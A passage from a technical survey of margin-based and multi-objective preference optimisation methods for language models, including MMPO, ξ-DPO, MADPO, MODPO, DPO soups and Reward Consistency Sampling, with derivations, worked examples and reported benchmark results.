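The derivative of the loss with respect to the implicit margin $m$ is $\sigma(m)-q$, which is zero at $m=k\delta$. Above that point, minimising the loss reduces the margin. In one illustration, responses scored 10 and 1 get a target probability of 0.95, and responses scored 10 and 7 get 0.7, so the implicit margins should settle at about 2.9 and 0.85. The developer chooses the scale $k$ that gives the best accuracy on held-out pairs. When only the scores are available, MMPO in effect uses them to approximate the judgements of a large panel of raters.

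Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B and tested it on MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. On UltraFeedback, MMPO scored 7.53 and DPO 7.40. Smoothing all labels by the same amount gave a score of 7.12. On SHP, a dataset in which Reddit votes provide the scores, DPO lowered the model's score from a starting point of 6.84 to 6.49, while MMPO raised it to 7.23. The SHP result is more convincing because Meng and colleagues found that MT-bench separates methods poorly and that small differences may be due to chance. Removing the closest SHP pairs and training with plain DPO raised the score to as much as 7.08, above the starting point but below MMPO.

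MMPO also behaved as the derivation predicts. In the third pass through the data, DPO's implicit margins on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score dropped, while MMPO's margins stayed moderate and its score improved. The average gap between predicted preference probabilities and actual outcomes fell from 0.198 to 0.097.

Fan and colleagues also start from a reachable target in ξ-DPO, but use the same one for every pair. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the average log-probabilities per token of the two responses. The method measures their gap as a ratio,

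$$\rho=\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}$$

which lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't involve $\beta$. It then minimises the squared distance between $\rho$ and a target $\xi$. To set $\xi$, the developer computes $\rho$ for every pair under the starting model and takes a high percentile. Fan and colleagues use the 95th for data labelled by a strong reward model, which they expect to have small gaps, and the 99.9th for data labelled by a weaker one. On their Llama 3 data with ArmoRM labels this gave $\xi=0.35$, which a pair reaches when the rejected response's average log-probability is about twice as negative as the chosen one's.

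The method also uses a function called LeakyReLU, which shrinks the loss almost to nothing once a pair has passed $\xi$, so the pair is hardly pulled back. Without this function, the length-controlled win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% of the model before training. A single target for every pair seems to work as a minimum, but to be disastrous when pairs that pass it are pulled back. IPO, the squared-loss method that Azar and colleagues proposed with their 2023 criticism of DPO, also pulls every pair towards one value, and it scored below SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of Meng and colleagues' settings. MMPO's pull does no such harm, presumably because each pair has its own target.

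With LeakyReLU, ξ-DPO beat a tuned SimPO in all four setups. It scored 47.1% against 43.8% and 57.5% against 55.6% on two datasets for Llama 3 8B, 33.2% against 30.2% on Mistral 7B, and 75.4% against 72.4% on Gemma 2 9B. It also beat AlphaDPO, a SimPO variant with a changing margin, in three of the four. Moving the percentile within the recommended range changed the results by about 1 point. ξ-DPO is currently the most practical of these methods for someone who wants a constant margin without searching over $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

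### More weight for close pairs, or a smaller target?

ODPO and γ-PO both learn less from close pairs. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (the method is MADPO) goes the other way. It first trains a reward model on the preference pairs, which gives each pair an explicit margin $h$. It then multiplies the DPO loss by

$$w(h)=\frac{\sigma\big(c\,h\big)}{\sigma(h)}$$

where the coefficient $c$ is above 1 when $|h|$ is below a threshold $\tau$, and below 1 when $|h|$ exceeds it. If $h$ is $-\tau$ or lower, so that the reward model strongly contradicts the label, the weight is simply 1, because the formula would otherwise explode.

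This weight implies a target margin. With Bradley-Terry labels, the first response wins with probability $\sigma(h)$, so its weighted share of the loss is $\sigma(h)\,w(h)=\sigma(ch)$, and the other response's share is $\sigma(-ch)$. The loss is therefore minimised at $m=ch$. For a pair with a true difference of 0.5, the optimum is 2 under MADPO with $c=4$ and 0.38 under ODPO's logarithmic offset.

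The paper states this result for all pairs, but it fails for pairs with $|h|\ge\tau$ because of the cap at $-\tau$. For those pairs, the weight on the unlikely label is 1 and the optimum is more than $h-0.69$. If $h=8$, for example, the optimum is above 7.3 however small $c$ is. Damping clear pairs can therefore slow their training, but it barely changes their optimum.

Amini and colleagues argue that the offset should reflect how much better one response is. A harmless answer should beat a toxic one by a large margin, while a slightly better summary needs only a small margin. Sun and colleagues add that the labels of close pairs are less reliable. By contrast, *Margin Adaptive DPO* argues that close pairs are the informative ones, because the model has little left to learn from obvious differences. It relies on an experiment from β-DPO, a 2024 method that adjusts $\beta$ from batch to batch.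 In the figures that Fan and colleagues reprint, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate on low-gap data from 43% to 33% and raised it on high-gap data from 7% to 31%. A lower $\beta$ lets the log-probabilities move further for the same implicit margin, and $c>1$ does the same for a single pair.

The MADPO paper tested the method with Qwen2.5 7B on Reddit summaries with human labels. A language model judged 1,000 held-out cases twice, with the order swapped, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. Depending on the sampling temperature, MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and by 2 to 11 points against β-DPO. Against the untrained model, the lead was 80 to 83 points for a version of MADPO that only amplified close pairs, 48 to 52 for one that only damped clear pairs, and 42 to 45 for DPO.

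It is less certain that learning harder from subtle differences explains this. When the reward model agrees with a label, $w(h)$ always lies between one half and two. With $c=4$, a pair with $h=1$ gets a weight of 1.34, while a pair with $h=-1$, where the reward model mildly disagrees with the label, gets 0.07. So the paper's "amplification" consists largely of ignoring labels that the reward model contradicts, and the ablation does not separate the two effects. If the reward model is right about those labels, MADPO works partly by filtering out label noise, which is much closer to Sun and colleagues' reasoning than it first appears.

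ODPO's experiments don't settle whether pairs with small score gaps should get a lower target. In the sentiment and toxicity tests, the classifier that labelled the pairs also graded the results, so a small gap meant a small gain in the final grade, and neglecting those pairs did little harm. In the summarisation test, the smallest possible gap was one point on the rating scale, which gives an offset of zero, so no pair had a lower target than in plain DPO.

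Chittepu and colleagues' comparison of sampling methods comes closer to a direct test. Iterative sampling gave weak preferences an equal share of training, and the model got better at ranking weak held-out pairs but worse at ranking strong ones. Its answers were also worse than those of a model trained with random sampling. This supports giving close pairs less influence on training, at least on UltraFeedback, where a language model assigns the scores and a narrow gap may be mostly scoring error. MADPO's argument would be more likely to hold on pairs that careful raters had labelled consistently.

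## Margins set by a user's weights: multi-objective DPO

The target margins so far came from raters' judgements of quality or from the model in training, but a target margin can also bring in a second objective. Suppose someone asks how to open a locked car without the key, and one response gives clear instructions while the other declines. A rater judging helpfulness prefers the instructions, and a rater judging harmlessness may well prefer the refusal. The right balance between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on who uses the model, since a roadside rescue firm and a school would want different behaviour.

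Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended DPO to multiple objectives in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. Their method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), trains on the labels for one objective and includes the others in the target margin, using weights that the user chooses.

### Preference vectors and Pareto fronts

A preference vector lists the weight a user gives each objective, and the weights sum to one. With 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the ideal model maximises 0.8 times the helpfulness reward plus 0.2 times the harmlessness reward, minus the usual KL penalty. The ratio of the weights sets the trade-off between the rewards, so here gaining one unit of helpfulness makes up for losing four units of harmlessness.

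Users with different weights need different models, so no single score can rank the results. One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model dominates. Developers approximate it by training a model for each of several preference vectors and plotting each model's average score on each objective. A method does better if its front lies further out, and a front is more useful if it also covers a wide range of trade-offs.

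Weighted sums can miss some compromises. Suppose the possible answers to a prompt score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. Neither extreme answer dominates the compromise, but no preference vector selects it, because its weighted score is always 0.4 and one of the extremes always scores at least 0.5. If the model can choose between answers at random, it can do better than the compromise on average, because giving each extreme answer half the time averages (0.5, 0.5). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) explains that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random, but can miss some if they must be deterministic. Language models sample their answers, so the result for random policies applies to them, although a user who asks only once gets one of the extremes and not the average.

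### From a weighted reward to a loss

The older approach, multi-objective RLHF, trains a reward model for each objective, weights their scores as the user specifies and runs reinforcement learning on the sum. Each new set of weights needs another round of reinforcement learning. MODPO trains toward the same ideal model with a loss much like DPO's.

Let $r_i$ be the true reward for objective $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The ideal model $\pi_w$ maximises

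$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The derivation of DPO works for any reward, including a weighted sum, so the same rearrangement gives

$$\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Raters don't label pairs by the weighted sum, though. Suppose the available pairs have labels for objective $k$, such as helpfulness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those labels depend on $r_k$ alone:

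$$p_k(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

To connect the two equations, solve the first for $r_k$:

$$r_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{w_k}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

Subtracting this expression for one response from the same expression for the other cancels the partition function, as in DPO. The true rewards for the other objectives are unknown, so MODPO uses the scores of auxiliary reward models. Let $\delta_i$ be the auxiliary score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let $m$ be the implicit margin, $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios. The loss for one pair is then

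$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{m}{w_k}-\frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\,\delta_i\Big)$$

MODPO therefore replaces DPO's scale $\beta$ with $\beta/w_k$ and subtracts a target margin that depends on the other objectives. Because the label comes from objective $k$ only, the chosen response can be worse on the others, and the target margin is then negative.

Zhou and colleagues justify this form with a proposition. Take any $\beta>0$ and any function $g(x,y)$. Up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, every reward then has the form

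$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-g(x,y)$$

for some model $\pi$. The proof applies DPO's reward equation to the sum $r+g$. If $\pi$ is the ideal model for that sum, then $r+g$ equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and moving $g$ to the other side gives the result. Setting $g=\frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k}w_i r_i$ and replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/w_k$ gives the MODPO form. So subtracting the auxiliary rewards doesn't restrict which rewards for objective $k$ the loss can represent. Whether training finds the right one is a separate matter.

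A developer first trains or downloads the auxiliary reward models, then trains one language model per preference vector, using the same auxiliary models each time. The loss needs only two more lines of code than DPO's.

If $w_k=1$, the target margin is zero and MODPO is plain DPO. The auxiliary reward can also be a simple rule, such as the length penalty that a script in Zhou and colleagues' code uses to train a summariser. That objective is R-DPO in another notation, with a penalty per token equal to the ratio of the two weights.

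### A pair on which the objectives disagree

Suppose a rater's choice is better by 1 unit of helpfulness and worse by 2 units of harmlessness. Helpfulness is objective $k$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the target margin is

$$\frac{1}{0.8}\times 0.2\times(-2)=-0.5$$

The ideal implicit margin is the weighted reward difference, $0.8\times1+0.2\times(-2)=0.4$. Inside the loss this becomes $0.4/0.8+0.5=1$, which matches the true helpfulness gap, as required for the model to predict the helpfulness labels correctly.

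With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the target margin is −8 and the ideal implicit margin is $0.2-1.6=-1.4$, so the model should now favour the rejected response. Even so, the expression inside the loss is again 1, since $-1.4/0.2+8=1$, and the model can thus predict that a helpfulness rater will prefer the chosen response.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Target margin | Ideal implicit margin |
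|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −8 | −1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −18 | −1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −198 | −1.97 |

The ideal margin changes sign at a helpfulness weight of two thirds. Suppose $\beta=0.5$ and the reference model assigns the two responses equal probability. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, the ideal model produces the more helpful response 2.2 times as often as the safer one. With the weights swapped, it produces the safer response 16 times as often as the more helpful one.

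As $w_k$ approaches zero, the target margin grows without limit, while the ideal implicit margin approaches −2, the harmlessness gap. The target grows because of the division by $w_k$, which also magnifies the implicit margin.

The loss does change character, however. Let $a=\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\delta_i$ be the weighted auxiliary gap. Multiplying the loss by $w_k$, which is constant within a training run, gives a quantity that approaches

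$$\max(0,\;a-m)$$

When $w_k$ is small, a pair raises the implicit margin $m$ until it reaches the auxiliary gap $a$, and then has almost no effect. If the dataset also contains opposite votes, they lower the margin to the same point. The loss is then smallest at $m=a$ however the votes split, which is right for a user who gives objective $k$ almost no weight.

The loss is undefined when $w_k = 0$, because it divides by $w_k$. Zhou and colleagues avoided this in their safety experiments by using a DPO-trained model as the auxiliary reward model for harmlessness. They took the scores from its implicit reward and used the model itself as the language model for a user who cares only about harmlessness. In their question-answering experiments, the smallest weight on the labelled objective was 0.1.

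### Is it equivalent to multi-objective RLHF?

Zhou and colleagues say that MODPO is guaranteed to produce the same optimal models as multi-objective RLHF. This is true for the loss averaged over random labels, which is lowest at the weighted reward difference. Other target margins that act as added rewards work the same way.

The equivalence fails when each pair has one fixed label, because the loss then has no finite minimum, as in plain DPO. Dividing by $w_k$ and subtracting a finite number doesn't give it one. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse the problem for DPO when no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. Under the same assumptions, MODPO approaches the same solutions whatever the preference vector, as long as $w_k>0$. If training could run forever,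 a user who puts 0.2 on helpfulness and one who puts 0.8 on it would get models with the same preferences on the training pairs.

The worked example shows how the weights can still matter in a real run. At weights of 0.2 and 0.8, with the implicit margin still at zero, the slope of the loss with respect to $m$ gives the strength of the push:

$$\frac{1}{w_k}\,\sigma\Big(\frac{a-m}{w_k}\Big)=5\,\sigma(-8)\approx0.0017$$

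If the rater had instead chosen the safer response, the target margin would be +8 and the push about 5, roughly 3,000 times as strong. With a helpfulness gap of 1, 73% of raters pick the more helpful response and 27% the safer one. Weighted by these shares, the minority's push is about 1.34 and the majority's about 0.0012, so the model moves towards −1.4, as the theory requires.

If the dataset contains only the majority's choice, the pair pushes the model very weakly towards the more harmful response. The model has to learn safety from other pairs, mainly those whose chosen response is both more helpful and safer. These pairs have a large positive target margin and push the model strongly. With one label per pair and a small $w_k$, MODPO therefore trains mostly on pairs where the objectives agree and relies on the model to generalise to the rest.

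The equivalence also needs accurate auxiliary rewards on the right scale. Even if each reward model ranks responses accurately, preference vectors don't mean much until the rewards are on a common scale. Suppose a harmlessness model's scores are ten times too large. A user who puts a weight of 0.2 on harmlessness and 0.8 on the other objective then gets a trade-off with 71% of the weight on harmlessness. This is a practical concern, because *reward-lens* measured two popular reward models and found a hundredfold difference in their typical gaps.

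The labels for objective $k$ must also fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer A to C. The ordering is consistent, but the log-odds are about 1 for each comparison, and because reward differences add, they should be about 2 for A over C. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a larger network can't remove this kind of error. MODPO's target margin can't remove it either, because the margin is also a difference of rewards. It only reduces the inconsistency to $w_k$ times its size.

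Lastly, the language model must be able to represent the ideal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs one case with restricted models in which RLHF produces the better policy and another in which DPO does. In an example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, DPO raises or lowers the true reward depending on how often the dataset compares each pair of responses, even with unlimited data. Both results concern ordinary DPO, but MODPO has the same problem because ordinary DPO is a special case of it.

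### DPO soups and loss weighting

Two simpler methods also extend DPO to several objectives, and both need preference labels for every objective.

DPO soups trains a separate DPO model for each objective and averages their parameters, using the preference vector as weights, so a new preference vector needs no further training. The idea comes from *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averaged models fine-tuned on different rewards. In theory, this should work because the implicit reward of an ideal DPO model for objective $i$ equals $r_i$ up to a shift that depends on the prompt. The weighted average of these implicit rewards therefore equals the user's weighted reward, up to a similar shift. But soups average parameters rather than log-probabilities, and the two are equivalent only if log-probabilities change linearly with the parameters. That is a fair approximation only when fine-tuning has changed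 the parameters slightly.

DPO loss weighting trains one model on all the labels and multiplies each objective's DPO loss by its weight. This sounds like MODPO but has a different optimum. Let $d_i$ be the first response's true lead over the second on objective $i$. With random labels and the same pairs for both objectives, the average loss is lowest where

$$\sigma(m)=w_1\,\sigma(d_1)+w_2\,\sigma(d_2)$$

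so loss weighting averages the probabilities of preference, whereas MODPO averages the rewards. In the worked example the two are close. Loss weighting gives 0.44 instead of 0.4 at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and −1.14 instead of −1.4 at 0.2 and 0.8.

The two methods give different margins when one gap is very large. Suppose the more helpful response is worse by 8 units of harmlessness instead of 2. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, MODPO's ideal margin falls to −0.8, so the model should favour the safer response. Under loss weighting, the margin is still 0.34, because a probability can't fall below zero however dangerous the response is. This is a serious weakness when a harm is rare but severe.

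### The original experiments

Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments on models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small and weak by later standards. For the safety task, they trained a reproduction of Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model, on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used harmlessness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

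The other task was long-form question answering on QA-Feedback, where a model answers from supplied Wikipedia passages. This dataset has overall preference labels and records of three kinds of error: irrelevant text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. Zhou and colleagues paired the overall preference with one error type at a time. They used published reward models for the errors and weighted the preference labels at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

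MODPO's baselines on both tasks were multi-objective RLHF and best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest weighted score. On the safety task, the baselines also included DPO soups and loss weighting.

In a controlled version of the safety task, two published reward models both relabelled the pairs and graded the results. MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF, and better than those of DPO soups and loss weighting, at both $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy for reinforcement learning because a model can achieve it by refusing to answer. At $\beta=0.5$, MODPO had a clearer lead but moved somewhat further from the reference model.

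They repeated the comparison with RLHF using the human labels, measuring win rates against the starting model. GPT-4 judged harmlessness and an older GPT-3.5 model judged helpfulness, because grading the responses for helpfulness violated GPT-4's content policy. MODPO again had the better Pareto front.

On question answering, MODPO outperformed multi-objective RLHF for all three error types at similar KL divergence. The same reward models that RLHF trained on also graded the answers, so the test should have favoured RLHF. RLHF probably did worse more because the reinforcement learning was difficult than because of its objective. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the relevance and factuality rewards may have made the gradients noisy, because they take only the values +1 and −1 for each part of a sentence. MODPO's lead was smaller for completeness, whose reward is continuous.

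The fronts also show somewhat better results for every method than a developer would get by default. Zhou and colleagues tested each model every tenth of a pass through the data and left out results that weren't on any front, so the curves show what each method could reach with the best choice of stopping point.

The difference in cost is easier to interpret.

| GPU hours to train one language model | MODPO | Multi-objective RLHF |
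|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

Training a front with six preference vectors would thus take about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with multi-objective RLHF. DPO soups would take even less GPU time because they need only one training run per objective.

The choice of labelled objective mattered little. Zhou and colleagues tried both harmlessness and helpfulness as the auxiliary objective, and for harmlessness they tried both a separate scoring layer and a DPO-trained model. No version was consistently best.

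The paper's sample answers illustrate what the weights do. When asked for the home address of the Secretary of State, the model trained only for helpfulness supplied one. The model with a helpfulness weight of 0.4 gave an office address, and the model with a weight of 0.1 declined. Intermediate weights didn't always lead to a sensible compromise. When asked how to sell drugs, the model with a weight of 0.4 said that it couldn't teach this and then recommended researching the local market.

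A high weight on factuality could also produce bad answers. One question asked how many Indian states the Congress party governed. According to the supplied passage, its alliance was in power in three states and one union territory, but the model with a weight of 0.9 on factuality answered that all 29 states and 7 union territories were under Congress. This is badly wrong, although Zhou and colleagues present it as a reduction in hallucination because the model trained only on overall preference had given the wrong number of states. In other cases, models with a high weight on factuality or completeness copied the passages word for word.

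### Three objectives, and data without pairs

MODPO needs preference labels for at least one objective. When there are none, Zhou and colleagues label pairs by tossing a coin and put the whole weighted reward into the target margin:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(m-\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i\Big)$$

Random labels favour neither response, so they add a dummy objective with a reward difference of zero. Because each label is equally likely, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(m-\sum_i w_i\delta_i)=\tfrac12$, which means the implicit margin $m$ equals the weighted reward difference $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$.

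The coin adds a good deal of noise. If the weighted gap between two responses is 0.4, the initial push is 0.60 when the coin picks the better response and 0.40 when it picks the worse one. Only the difference between these carries any information. Including every pair in both orders would remove the noise. With $z$ as the implicit margin minus the weighted reward gap, the average loss for a pair becomes

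$$\log\big(2\cosh(z/2)\big)\approx\log2+\frac{z^2}{8}$$

For small errors this is almost a squared error, so the method is close to that of Fisch and colleagues, who use least squares to train the implicit margin to match a reward model's score difference. Such a loss is minimised at a finite margin for every pair, so it also avoids the problem with pairs labelled once.

Zhou and colleagues used random labels in a three-objective test on QA-Feedback, combining relevance, factuality and completeness at ten preference vectors whose weights were multiples of one third. A model can improve both factuality and completeness by copying the passages, so this was close to a test with two objectives. They therefore ran a second version that replaced completeness with the overall preference labels. MODPO's front dominated multi-objective RLHF's in both versions, and by a large margin in the second.

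### Later comparisons

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared MODPO with DPO soups and loss weighting on BeaverTails and on HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. MODPO generally produced the best Pareto front of the three, which supports the original result.

Li and colleagues also counted how often objectives favour different responses. In BeaverTails, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict in 54% of pairs. In HelpSteer, at least two objectives conflict in 12% of pairs when there are three objectives and 18% when there are five. To measure the effect, they trained Alpaca 7B on subsets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs had conflicts. The fronts of both MODPO and DPO soups got worse as the share of conflicts rose. With fewer conflicts, however, the models covered a narrower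 range of trade-offs. This makes sense because a preference vector can change which response is better only in pairs where the objectives conflict.

On a conflicting pair, loss weighting adds the losses $-\log\sigma(m)$ and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The weighted sum has a minimum at a margin of $m=\log(w_1/w_2)$, which is 1.39 for weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Conflicting labels therefore give loss weighting a finite target that depends only on the weights, not on how much better each response is. Li and colleagues use loss weighting as an example to explain the damage, but they incorrectly describe the two losses as exact opposites.

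In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested MODPO on newer models. They weighted all objectives equally, so they measured one point on each front. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, as scored by reward models. The last two columns are for a subset in which the helpfulness and honesty labels disagree. "Pooled DPO" trains one model on the labels for all objectives, which amounts to loss weighting with equal weights.

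| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness, conflicting subset | Honesty, conflicting subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| Pooled DPO | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| DPO soups | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 0.613 | 0.339 |

MODPO's lead over DPO soups is small, and on the conflicting subset each method scores higher on one objective. The collapse of pooled DPO is more striking. If every pair appears once in each order, the loss is lowest at an implicit margin of zero, so in theory training shouldn't change the model. But the margin also stays at zero if both responses become much less probable by the same factor, which may be what happened.

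Other results were less favourable to MODPO. On mathematics problems, it scored 72.8% for accuracy and 73.7% for engagement, almost the same as DPO soups (72.6% and 73.5%). In tutoring dialogues, it matched pooled DPO on accuracy but scored lower on engagement (0.36 against 0.45). MODPO looks like a good choice when objectives often conflict, but otherwise no better than simpler methods. Newer methods have since overtaken it. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) names AMoPO, from 2025, as the best method of the MODPO type.

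### What weights can't express

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They evaluated with automatic graders rather than people, used at most three objectives, and didn't test multi-turn dialogue or mathematics, which Shen and colleagues later did. They also assumed that people's preferences combine linearly, which may not be true.

With linear weights, enough of one quality can compensate for any lack of another. A user who would reject a dangerous answer however helpful it was can express this in a preference vector only by putting all the weight on harmlessness. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) instead maximises one main objective subject to minimum levels for the others.

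A positive weight doesn't guarantee improvement on an objective either. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) analyses a small training step on a weighted reward and finds that an objective improves only if its reward has a positive covariance with the weighted sum over the model's own responses. Suppose the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the covariance for harmlessness is $0.8\times(-0.5)+0.2\times1=-0.2$, so the model becomes more harmful. In this example, harmlessness improves only if its weight is above one third.

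## Other ways to train for several objectives

MODPO needs a new training run for each preference vector and an auxiliary reward model for every objective but one. It also assumes that the user wants a weighted sum of rewards. Later methods drop some of these requirements by choosing different preference pairs, combining the gradients of the separate objectives, or training one model that takes the user's weights in its prompt.

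### Pairs on which the objectives disagree

The simplest change is to the training data. Take one prompt with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let $m$ be the implicit margin of the first over the second and $q=\sigma(m)$ the probability that the model implicitly gives to the first being better. The direction that raises $m$ is

$$h=\beta\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

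A step on an objective's DPO loss moves the model along $(1-q)h$ if the objective's label favours $y_1$, and along $-qh$ if it favours $y_2$. Two objectives that agree on the pair move the model in the same direction, and two that disagree move it in opposite directions. At the start of training $q$ is one half, so opposing steps cancel if the objectives have equal weights. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for any number of objectives, which all share the direction $h$ and differ only in its coefficient.

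MODPO multiplies $h$ by the push from the earlier worked example, $\frac{1}{w_k}\sigma\big(\frac{a-m}{w_k}\big)$, where $a$ is the weighted auxiliary gap. This factor is always positive, so a conflict weakens the push towards the chosen response but does not reverse it.

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, base a data-selection rule on this. They call a pair reward-consistent if the chosen response scores higher on every objective. According to their lemma, adding a second objective to the loss changes the gradient in a direction that doesn't oppose the first objective if and only if the pair is reward-consistent. This holds if the comparison keeps the division by $w_k$, but it can fail when the comparison is with plain DPO. With equal weights, a conflicting gap of −0.5 and $m=0$, the factor is 0.76 for MODPO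 and 0.5 for plain DPO, so the conflicting pair has a larger effect under MODPO. The lemma also covers only one pair at a time. It doesn't guarantee that both objectives improve over a training run, because each update also changes the model's answers to other prompts.

Xu and colleagues found that conflicts are common. In HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer, 60% of pairs fail the test for helpfulness and harmlessness. To measure the effect of such pairs, they took a Llama 3 8B model they had already trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on different subsets of the same data. The harmless rate is the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, judging helpfulness alone, preferred the trained model's response to that of the model before any preference training.

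| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Conflicting only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Agreeing only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

The agreeing pairs kept the model safe but produced only a fifth of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subset was too small, but the conflicting subset was also smaller than the full dataset and produced the largest gain. Much of what the model learned about helpfulness seems to have come from the conflicting pairs, which made it less safe.

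Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS) replaces conflicting pairs instead of only deleting them. It draws eight new responses to each prompt, adds the original two, and scores all ten on every objective. It then keeps the pair with the widest gap among those in which one response scores higher on every objective. Sampling took 15 minutes and training took 40 on eight GPUs, so the extra time is modest. The next table shows results for training on both objectives at once.

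| Method | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| DPO soups | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| New pairs with the best and worst average score | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| RCS | 96.3% | 77.0% |

RCS beats MODPO by 27 points on harmlessness, but nearly all of that lead comes from new responses scored by ArmoRM, whereas MODPO used the original pairs. The filter for agreement between objectives added 2 points of harmlessness and 7 of helpfulness compared with the row without it. MODPO's weights are also unclear, since one appendix gives equal weights and another gives 0.9 to the labelled objective.

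When Xu and colleagues trained for the objectives in sequence on HelpSteer2, the filter looked more like a way to choose a trade-off between them, raising the harmless rate from 70.0% to 84.2% but lowering the helpfulness win rate from 69.6% to 62.9%. In a similar experiment on UltraFeedback, they put some mildly conflicting pairs back. With 10% of such pairs, the harmless rate fell from 84.4% to 82.1% and the win rate rose from 71.1% to 73.0%. With 20%, the harmless rate was 75.0% and the win rate was 74.3%. Changing the share of conflicting pairs can therefore adjust the trade-off, as a crude substitute for a preference vector.

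### What the conflicting pairs contain

The winner depends on the user's weights only in conflicting pairs. A dataset without them can teach a model which responses are good, but not how much helpfulness to give up for a unit of harmlessness. MODPO's target margin encodes this trade-off.

RCS accepts weights, but uses them only to pick the agreeing pair with the widest gap. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the harmless rate from 93.8% to 97.5% and lowered the win rate from 78.8% to 71.1%. These effects are fairly small for such a large change in weight, though the harmless rate had little room to rise.

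Vu and colleagues directly tested what happens when training excludes conflicts. Their method, OGC-DPO, selects which labels to buy on a limited budget. Each query covers one pair and one objective, so a developer might buy a pair's helpfulness label but not its harmlessness label. A small estimator for each objective $k$ predicts the probability $p_k$ that the label will favour the first response. The method prioritises queries where $|q-p_k|$ is large and the gradient direction is new for that objective. "Objective-conditioned" refers to this choice of labels, since the trained model doesn't take a user's weights as input.

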